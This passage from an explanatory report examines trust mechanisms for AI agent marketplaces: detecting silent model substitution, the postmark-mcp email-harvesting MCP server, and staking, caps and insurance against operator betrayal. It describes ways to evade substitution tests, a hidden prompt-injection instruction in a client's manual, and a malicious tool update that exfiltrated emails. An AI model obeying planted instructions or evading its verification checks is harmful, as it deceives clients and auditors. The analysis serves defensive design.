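Binding the record to a legal person is the best way to handle the sale of a key, because the seller remains responsible for whatever the buyer does with it. It doesn't help when someone buys the company, because the company's name and credentials remain valid. The credential issuer would have to recheck who controls the company. An operator who hoped to sell an agent one day could set up a separate company for it from the start.

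Limits on what an agent can take work even if no one notices that it was sold. The 2011 Bazaar design caps a seller's undelivered work at the value of its past sales, so a thief would have little reason to pay more than 300 dollars for a translation agent with 300 dollars of sales. This holds whether the thief buys the agent's token, its key or the company that owns it.

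## Can anyone tell that the model behind an agent has been changed?

An operator can turn the translator into a different agent without selling it, by replacing the language model overnight and keeping the same token, key, company and ratings. The operator's instructions and glossaries still have some influence on the work, but the new model will make different mistakes. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on the same small programming repair. In one round, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and reported back, while MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests first. A client could learn little about how careful DeepSeek is from a good record earned with MiniMax.

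The most obvious reason for an operator to swap models is to save money. In March 2026, a million tokens of output cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 40 cents from GPT-4.1-nano (Fang, Feng et al., 2026, *KBF*). An operator may also want a better model, or have to switch because the vendor is withdrawing the old one. A dishonest operator may swap shortly before abandoning the agent's identity.

Some operators don't know that their model has changed. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, a fixed set of model weights, from an endpoint, the web address that serves it. A model name ending in "latest" can point to different checkpoints at different times. Operators also buy access through resellers, which can substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference.

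A typical agent identity includes a service address or a key but not the model, so it doesn't show when the model has been changed. For example, an agent's signature on a translation is equally valid whichever model wrote it.

### How often do sellers substitute models?

The main measurements cover companies that sell access to models, not the agents that use those models. Bruckner cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that didn't match those from the vendor's own weights.

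Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and found 7 inconsistent with the official model. Across all eleven platforms they examined, 12 of 42 endpoints were inconsistent. Ten of those 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

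A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since a reseller might have changed some setting. But chance probably doesn't explain most of the mismatches. If the test wrongly flagged one honest endpoint in 20, it would have flagged only one or two of the 28.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A client that suspects a swap can usually only send messages and read the replies, which is called black-box testing. Fang and colleagues use obscure facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. Most models know the common facts, and no model answers the most obscure questions consistently. In between are questions that one model answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models give different answers. The test works like this:

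1. The tester asks the official model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers.
2. The tester asks for each answer again under different settings and keeps the questions whose answers stay the same. The tester can also drop any that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
3. The tester asks the remaining questions once more, to measure how often the official model contradicts itself.
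4. The tester puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint, ten at a time, and counts the mismatches.

The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions, and the official model gave inconsistent answers to about three of them. Because that count could be low by chance, the method allows for a true rate as high as 4.4 percent. At that rate, 16 or more mismatches would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so an endpoint fails at about 16 mismatches, or 7 percent. On the six platforms, the two Sonnet endpoints that failed had mismatch rates of 13 and 44 percent.

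In controlled tests on 16 models, the method caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price class and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. One check costs 24 cents for Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra, which is affordable for a 30-dollar manual. However, a translation agent could refuse to answer chemistry questions. The researchers also sent the questions through three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, and got no false alarms, but they tested only honest set-ups there.

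### Random numbers and coding habits

Bruckner's test needs only one word per answer. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often returned 47 and Llama 3.3 most often returned 53. The full test has ten such requests, including a colour, an animal and a coin flip, in each of four languages. The tester repeats each one about 15 times and measures how much the answers differ from the official model's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Across 165 models, two samples from the same model were typically 0.14 apart, compared with 0.46 for samples from different models.

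Some honest endpoints differ more from the official model than some swapped ones do, so any cut-off produces errors. At the cut-off where both kinds of error are equally common, the test misses 7.3 percent of swaps and wrongly flags 7.3 percent of honest endpoints. A short version with about 120 queries has an error rate of 10.6 percent. If one agent in ten had secretly changed its model, a full check of 1,000 agents would catch 93 of the 100 swaps but also flag 66 of the 900 honest agents. A registry should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not to penalize. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before they answer, so the results don't cover some agents.

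Wang and colleagues test a coding agent by observing how it works on three small programming jobs, each in two versions. The first job shows whether the agent checks its work without being told to, and the second shows how it reacts when the first test run fails for a temporary reason. In the third, a test contradicts the client's instructions. The six runs produce 272 measurements, which a program compares with those from earlier runs of known models.

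When the true model was one of 24 known ones, the program identified it 91 to 99 percent of the time. In a harder test that included some unknown models, it correctly recognised only 71 to 76 percent of samples from known models and mistook 12 to 15 percent of samples from unknown models for known ones.

The tester has to run the software around the model, because the same model behaves differently in different software. The test therefore suits a company that wants to check the model service behind its own coding agent. It is no use to the manufacturer, which sees only the finished translation.

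### When only some jobs go to a cheaper model

A careful cheat still uses the promised model for most requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method of Fang and colleagues caught 95 percent of cheats only once the share of requests answered by a budget model reached 15 to 34 percent. When the substitute was in the same class as the promised model, the share had to reach 22 to 55 percent.

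Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for smaller shares. Like a rerun, it needs a copy of the promised model. The tester sends ordinary requests to the endpoint and uses the copy to calculate how surprising each word of each reply is. Every reply then gets a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings may make all its replies a little more surprising, so the test first adjusts the copy's temperature, which controls how varied its word choices are, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, because a substitute model tends to produce a few replies that look odd at any temperature. In one trial with Qwen3.8-27B, six such replies out of 200 were enough to flag the endpoint.

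With 200 requests, the test detected a substitute that answered one in ten of them at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. At the 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. The requests cost less than 16 cents. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform, the test caught at most 7 percent of cases with long replies, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. Clients may not mind the substitution if the two models are equally good, but models that word their replies similarly can still differ in accuracy.

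### With the provider's help

A provider that agrees to an audit can make the check much easier. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an auditor gives each model a secret list of about 30 percent of its vocabulary. A small add-on makes the model more likely to use the listed words in the summary of its reasoning, which some services show next to the answer. The auditor later needs only the published summary to count those words and check whether they fit the promised model.

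The table compares the five tests. The figures come from different experiments, so they show roughly what each test can do and are not a ranking.

| Test | What the tester sends or reads | Swaps caught | Honest cases it gets wrong | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 105 to 681 short questions | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 | Access to the official model |
| Bruckner | About 600 one-word answers | 93% | 7% | Access to the official model |
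| Wang and colleagues | Six programming runs | 85–88% of unknown models | 24–29% | Control of the agent's software |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 ordinary requests | At least 69% in most tests, with a tenth of requests swapped | Up to 7% | A copy of the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The reasoning summary | 97.5–100% on average | 1% | The provider's cooperation |

The last test checks only the summary, so a provider could write the summary with the promised model and the translation with a cheaper one. A dishonest provider also has no reason to volunteer for the test, although a registry could require providers to take part before it lists them.

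### How tests go wrong

Ordinary changes to an agent's instructions can cause false alarms. Fang and colleagues tried an older test under six combinations of instructions and settings, and it flagged the honest endpoint in 29 of 30 trials. Their own test produced no false alarms. The test by Mei and colleagues flagged one honest provider, which openly adds its own instructions, in 79 to 99 percent of audits. Nearly every agent adds instructions, so testers would have to recalibrate this method before using it on agents.

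A detection method can also miss a model that has been compressed to lower precision. Fang and colleagues' method flagged none of the nine compressed versions they tried. This is convenient if the compression does no harm, but an operator could also compress a model to cut costs without being detected.

Official models change too. Six months after Fang and colleagues prepared their questions, the official GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent, so an honest reseller would have failed a check based on the old answers.

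As with planted tasks, an operator who recognises a test can treat it differently, and requests for random numbers would stand out among translation jobs. Bruckner argues that a tester can reword these requests endlessly, but he left the effect of rewording to future work. Fang and colleagues tried four other formats, including everyday questions sent one at a time, and detected all ten swaps with each. Even so, the operator could send every trivia question to the good model. Mei and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this because it uses ordinary requests.

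An operator can also attack the secret word lists. Average detection fell to 79 percent when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the summaries and replaced many of the words. A substitute model they trained on genuine summaries passed the audit in up to 63 percent of attempts.

### People posing as agents

A client may also mistake a person for a program. *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) describes Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within three days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site had not protected the agents' access tokens, so anyone could impersonate an agent.

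The tests above wouldn't reliably expose such a person, who could forward the test questions to the promised model and do the valuable jobs personally. This might even improve a translation. The substitution matters more when the agent manages money, because clients may have chosen it expecting a program to follow fixed rules.

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an attempt to prove that no person is involved. Its agent, TEE_HEE, has sole control of its X account, so nobody else should be able to post from it. This is evidence about who controls the account, but people can still influence the agent through what it reads.

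### What should happen to the record after an upgrade?

Suppose the translator has completed 500 jobs, all of them good. Its operator then swaps the model, and the next ten manuals are bad. The share of good jobs falls only from 100 to 98 percent. It would fall below 90 percent only after 56 bad manuals, for which clients would have paid $1,680.

A registry could require a new identity for each model, or keep a versioned record in which each rating names the model that did the job and each model has its own score. It could also use a probation rule, which would discount the old record, as after a sale, until the new model had been shown to perform well. The table shows the results of the Beta formula for each policy, with a probation rule that counts the 500 old jobs as ten.

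| Policy | Just after the swap | After ten bad jobs | After ten good jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous record | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| New identity | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Versioned record, new model's score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Probation | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Giving an agent a new identity whenever its model changes warns clients clearly, but honest operators would have to rebuild their reputations after every upgrade. This could happen often, since Fang and colleagues added 13 models released between March and September 2026 to their tests. A new identity also gives a bad operator an excuse to drop past complaints against it.

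The versioned record gives the same warning without hiding anything, because a client can see both that the new model is untested and that the operator did 500 good jobs with the old one. The entry should name an exact version or list every name the vendor uses for it, which is how Wang and colleagues define a model claim. A registry could add a probation rule for expensive work, for instance by limiting the translator to 100-dollar jobs until the new model has completed 20.

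All of these policies except the continuous record depend on the operator declaring the swap. Operators are more tempted to say nothing when they would lose more reputation by declaring it, which is another reason to prefer versions to new identities. Hardware attestation could confirm the declared model if the operator runs it on its own server. If the model is behind someone else's endpoint, a black-box test could at least show that the declaration is doubtful.

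A registry can also monitor results for a sudden change, even without any information about the model. If the translator completes 500 jobs without a failure, there is 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.6 percent. At that rate, two or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 600 batches of ten jobs. A second complaint within ten jobs is therefore enough to justify a warning, whatever the cause, but this works only if complaints arrive promptly.

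## When does it pay to betray a good reputation, and how large must a stake be?

A warning on the translator's record does little harm to an operator who is about to abandon that identity. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in the early days of eBay, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999). In their model, strangers meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1.

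If nobody can change names, people can punish a cheat at the next meeting, and almost everyone cooperates. But if new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so the others have to treat all newcomers badly. Otherwise, a new name would be as good as an honest record. Friedman and Resnick call this treatment "paying dues" and prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better.

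If a tenth of the people leave each round and newcomers replace them, the dues reduce the payoff from full cooperation by about 5 percent. The loss is this small only because a cheat in the model gains so little from each meeting. An agent that could run off with a 5,000-dollar advance would have to pay far higher dues before clients could trust it.

Newcomers' dues take several forms. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and newcomers who traded cards for the game Magic had to send theirs first. A new translation agent could similarly deliver its first manuals before asking for payment.

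Friedman and Resnick also propose a way to avoid the dues. An intermediary checks each person's identity and signs one identifier for them per marketplace, using a cryptographic method that keeps it from seeing the identifier. A cheat then can't return under a second name without borrowing someone else's identity, and honest users stay anonymous. But this doesn't deter someone who plans to steal once and never return.

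### Fifteen clean versions in two days

The best-known betrayal through an agent tool involved postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had copied Postmark's code and published it on npm under the same name. According to the security company Koi, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

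The npm package postmark-mcp behaved well for about two days before it turned malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first release to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. These dates don't fit Koi's presentation of the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months before they turn malicious.

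The damage is also uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but it guessed the share of downloads in active use and the number of emails per organisation. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total.

Users probably relied less on the tool's short record than on Postmark's name and the developer's GitHub profile, which Koi found full of legitimate projects. Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own server on npm, so the case is partly an impersonation. It also shows how easily someone can produce a long list of harmless releases. The tool's age would have been a better warning sign, although a more patient attacker could wait until the tool was older.

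When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package without replying. Copies already installed kept forwarding users' email. The developer had put up no deposit, so there was nothing to take as a penalty.

### What an operator gains by cheating

Gatta and colleagues model the choice between keeping a reputation and exploiting it for immediate gain. An agent's record has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. Higher values of both attract more business, which brings more future income but also means clients entrust more money to the agent today.

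Let v be the volume of business that passes through the agent in one period. The other quantities are:

- **e, the extractable share:** the part of that volume the operator could steal
- **f, the fee:** the part that an honest operator earns
- **r, the re-entry cost:** what it costs to get back into business after cheating
- **s, the stake share:** the deposit, as a share of volume
- **a, the capital cost:** what the operator gives up by locking away each dollar of the deposit

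A cheat steals ev but loses the stake and pays to start again. An honest operator earns the fee and bears the cost of the locked money. For a single period, the payoffs are:

Cheating: (e − s)v − r

Honest work: fv − asv

Honest work pays better when the second amount is larger, which means that

s > (e − f − r/v) / (1 − a)

The required share is highest when the agent has the most business. If the maximum volume is 1, the extractable share 0.8, the fee 0.05, the re-entry cost 0.05 and the capital cost 0.02, the stake must exceed 0.70 / 0.98, or about 71 percent of volume. On 1,000 dollars of business, that is 714 dollars. At that stake, cheating and honest work both yield 36 dollars. A cheat would take 800 dollars, lose the 714 and spend 50 on starting again, while an honest operator would earn 50 and pay 14 in capital costs.

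This figure is a minimum because it leaves out the cost of doing the work well. If good work costs 20 dollars per 1,000 dollars of business, the threshold rises to about 73 percent. The model also assumes that a cheat always loses the stake.

### How future income changes the stake

An honest operator also keeps its future business. Gatta and colleagues value that business using a discount factor. A factor of 0.9 means that a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents now, so 50 dollars in every period is worth 500 dollars in total. The table applies their formula to the numbers above, on the assumption that a cheat who starts again gets only 1 percent of the maximum business from then on.

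| Discount factor | Stake needed, as a share of volume |
|---|---|
| Future income ignored | 71% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.95 | None |

The lower figures are safe only if rebuilding a reputation is slow. A cheat who can buy a convincing new history for a few dollars loses little future income, so the required stake rises back towards 71 percent. An operator who plans to retire next month also has little future income to lose, and a marketplace cannot detect that plan.

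A better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat. When records change slowly and there is no stake, this happens if e(1 − discount factor) is greater than f, where e is the extractable share and f is the fee. With e at 0.8 and f at 0.05, the condition holds for operators whose discount factor is below about 0.94, meaning they place less value on the future. The agent with the best record may therefore be the riskiest one to pay in advance.

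Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, with records that improve or decay over time. They tested 300 levels of reputation against 300 levels of maturity, with an extractable share of 0.7 and a fee of 0.06. Larger stakes and higher discount factors generally reduced the number of combinations in which cheating was profitable. In one test with records that changed very slowly, stakes of up to 30 percent of volume removed every such combination.

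Cheating generally paid in more cases when the operator could keep using the damaged identity than when it had to start afresh, because one theft barely changes the average of a long record. One rating of zero, for example, would lower the translator's average only from 97 to 96.5. Human buyers may react more strongly. HackerNoon cites a study of eBay in which sellers' weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent after their first negative rating. A theft would hardly affect the choice of a buying agent that looks only at the average, so a registry should show a proven theft separately.

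A stake can also reduce the quality of honest work. In the model, raising the stake never leads operators to put in more effort and may lead them to put in less, because the cost of locking up money makes extra business less profitable. This is a reason to set the stake no higher than necessary.

### Working out the amount

A marketplace can apply this reasoning in three steps. Suppose the translator has taken prepayment for 30 manuals at 30 dollars each and an advance of 1,100 dollars for later work.

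1. Add up everything the operator could take at once. Here it is 900 + 1,100, or 2,000 dollars. The size of a typical job is irrelevant, because a cheat can abandon all of them on the same day.
2. Subtract the future income that the operator would lose by cheating, say 600 dollars. This leaves 1,400.
3. Divide by the chance that slashing succeeds. If that is 0.7, the stake must be at least 1,400 / 0.7, or 2,000 dollars.

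At that amount, a cheat gains 2,000 dollars but loses 600 in future income and an average of 1,400 (0.7 × 2,000) from the stake, so cheating and honesty pay the same.

The value of a good reputation is easy to overestimate. HackerNoon describes a 2006 experiment in which an established eBay seller sold matching postcards under his own name and under new accounts. The established name earned 8.1 percent more. On a $30 manual, that would be $2.43, so the translator would need 247 jobs to earn an extra $600. This calculation leaves out any additional orders a good name may bring in. If the marketplace can't tell how long an operator intends to stay, it should assume the operator would lose no future earnings by cheating, which raises the stake to $2,857.

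The third step depends on the kind of fraud. A client that receives no manual will notice at once and can easily prove it. A client that can't read Portuguese might have only one chance in five of discovering a wrong voltage in time, and the stake would then have to be 7,000 dollars. Random checks by a validator would reduce the required stake.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a marketplace that agents govern through smart contracts, and it sets stakes by a similar rule. The stake equals the job's value divided by the product of the chance of detection and the share of the stake that a cheat loses. For high-risk work, this gives a stake of about 3.76 times the job's value, or $376,000 for a $100,000 job.

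Most of that multiple comes from mild punishment. In the worked example, an agent that fails loses only 33 percent of its stake, which implies a detection chance of about 0.8. If the agent lost its whole stake, a deposit of about $124,000 would be enough. Taking only part of a stake is fairer to operators who make honest mistakes, but it requires everyone to deposit three times as much.

### Withdrawals, false claims and judges

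A stake is useless if the operator can withdraw it before anyone discovers the fraud, so it has to stay locked until clients have had time to complain. Every job that a client could still complain about counts as open in the first step. If a translator earns 150 dollars a day from five manuals and clients need six months to discover a wrong voltage, about 27,000 dollars is at risk, more than most one-person businesses could deposit. For an agent that sells share prices, the same calculation might cover only a few minutes of trade.

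Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that handles such claims. The operator deposits money in a smart contract and makes a promise that a program can check, for example that the agent will send email only to people on a certain list. Software around the agent records each tool call and sends the client a signed fingerprint of the log so far. A claim then works like this:

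1. The client names the broken promise and puts up a bond.
2. The operator has three days to send the log to an independent verifier.
3. The verifier compares the log with the fingerprints and runs the check.
4. If the agent broke the promise, or the log is missing or altered, the client gets a fixed payout and its bond back. Otherwise the operator gets the bond.

On three sets of test tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. The rate rose to 79.8 percent when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other details in a fixed format. If every victim made a claim, the stake in the example above would be about $2,200 at the lower rate and $1,750 at the higher one.

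The system would probably have missed postmark-mcp. It records what the agent asks a tool to do and what the tool returns. The malicious line of code was inside the tool, so the log would have shown an ordinary email to an approved recipient.

The checks also found violations in 6.7 to 7.4 percent of cases where there were none. This could attract clients who make claims at random. With a payout of 100 dollars and an error rate of 6.7 percent, such claims are profitable unless the bond is more than about 7 dollars. A client who had learned which jobs tend to produce these errors could make much more.

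A client can also provoke a real violation, for instance by hiding text in the manual that tells the translator to email a stranger. Hua and colleagues would still pay the client, because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever its users write. That standard is reasonable for a commercial product, but a client who found one instruction that worked could repeat it in new sessions until the deposit was gone.

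A stake also requires someone to decide whether an agent has misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick note that a bond needs such an authority, while an entry fee works without one. Hua and colleagues limit the authority's role by accepting only promises that a program can check, such as "the agent will not pay account 183509", which rules out promises like "the translation will be good".

Somebody has to judge the rest, and it matters where their pay comes from. In one of Ruan and Zhang's worked examples, slashing brings in $31,020 of the treasury's $51,020 monthly income, and the treasury pays the human adjudicators, so they would have some reason to find agents guilty. Giving the slashed money to the victim avoids this but encourages false claims. Panels whose members earn more for agreeing with each other have the problems described earlier.

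### Harm that no stake can cover

In an example from Hua and colleagues, the operator deposits 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and each claim pays 0.1 ether, so the deposit covers ten claims. If one faulty update harmed 50 clients, 40 of them would have to wait for the operator to add money, which a thief would never do. The payout is also the same whether the client lost a few cents or a company database. The researchers tested their system on Base's live network, but with only 16 claims.

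A wrong voltage in a safety manual could injure someone, and the emails that postmark-mcp copied may have contained password resets. No operator of a 30-dollar translation service could deposit enough to cover the damage in either case. For the most extreme harms, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a dedicated mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support. It would be cheaper for the manufacturer to pay a bilingual engineer to check the pages on wiring.

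### Who can afford to take part?

A payment large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with an entry fee in a market where a dollar is worth 1 unit of benefit to a poor person and 0.01 to a rich one. Suppose people stay for ten rounds on average, so honest trade is worth at most 10 units to each of them. Only a fee of more than $100 will deter a rich person who gains 1 unit by cheating, and no poor person would pay that much.

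A stake burdens honest operators less than a fee because they get it back. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, locking up $376,000 for an eight-hour job costs only about $34, but the operator must first have $376,000. Ruan and Zhang propose letting small operators pool their deposits, with most of any penalty falling on the member at fault. They acknowledge that a careless pool manager could let in bad agents and leave the other members with part of the losses.

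Another idea is to require a smaller stake from agents with a good record. HackerNoon gives the example of an agent with a $10,000 stake and 500 completed jobs getting terms that would otherwise require $50,000. This would help honest operators with little money, but it would also help someone planning a betrayal, because the required stake shrinks as the amount worth stealing grows. If slashing succeeds 70 percent of the time, a $40,000 discount lowers the expected penalty by $28,000. The discount is then safe only if the operator would lose at least that much future income by cheating, which 500 small jobs do not show.

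### Caps, delayed payment and insurance

Besides requiring a stake, a marketplace can make betrayal unprofitable by limiting how much clients have at risk, paying the agent later, or arranging for someone else to cover the losses.

| Measure | How it helps | What it costs an honest newcomer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | A cheat loses the deposit | Cash before the first job | Someone has to prove the fault in time |
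| Exposure cap | A cheat can take only a limited amount | Slower growth | Doesn't limit harm other than lost payments |
| Delayed payment | A cheat has nothing to run off with | A wait for income | A dishonest client can refuse to pay |
| Insurance | Victims get their money back | A premium | The operator may become less careful |

An exposure cap lowers the total in the first step of the calculation. If the translator could never hold more than 600 dollars of clients' money, and would lose 600 dollars of future income by cheating, it would need no stake. *AgentValve* applies such a limit to a whole group of dishonest agents. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a budget ceiling for each tier of agent. It also suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead of money and forfeit it if they drop to a lower tier.

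Delayed payment suits newcomers who have skills but no savings. Suppose the marketplace pays the translator 20 dollars for each manual at once and holds back another 10 until the complaint period ends. After 200 manuals, if none of the complaint periods has ended, the translator has a 2,000-dollar stake that its operator didn't have to put up in advance. Until then, the marketplace could cap the size of its open jobs. Neither measure would have helped the users of postmark-mcp, who weren't paying for anything. They needed a limit on where the tool could send their email.

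Insurance is the only one of the four designed to compensate victims when the operator can't pay. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a common standard for combining escrow, collateral, claims and reimbursement in a single job. Ruan and Zhang's marketplace would put 1 percent of each payment into an insurance pool, along with half of all slashed stakes. Without the slashed money, replacing one stolen $10,000 payment would take the contributions from 100 jobs of that size.

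Commercial insurers have little experience to draw on. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the risk from the most advanced agents was still largely unpriced in July 2026. An insurer that had to pay for the translator's mistakes would have good reason to test the translator before offering cover, and to raise the premium after a change of owner or model. The insurer would need records of real failures to set the price, because relying on ERC-8004 averages would give the cheapest insurance to the operators with the most fake ratings.
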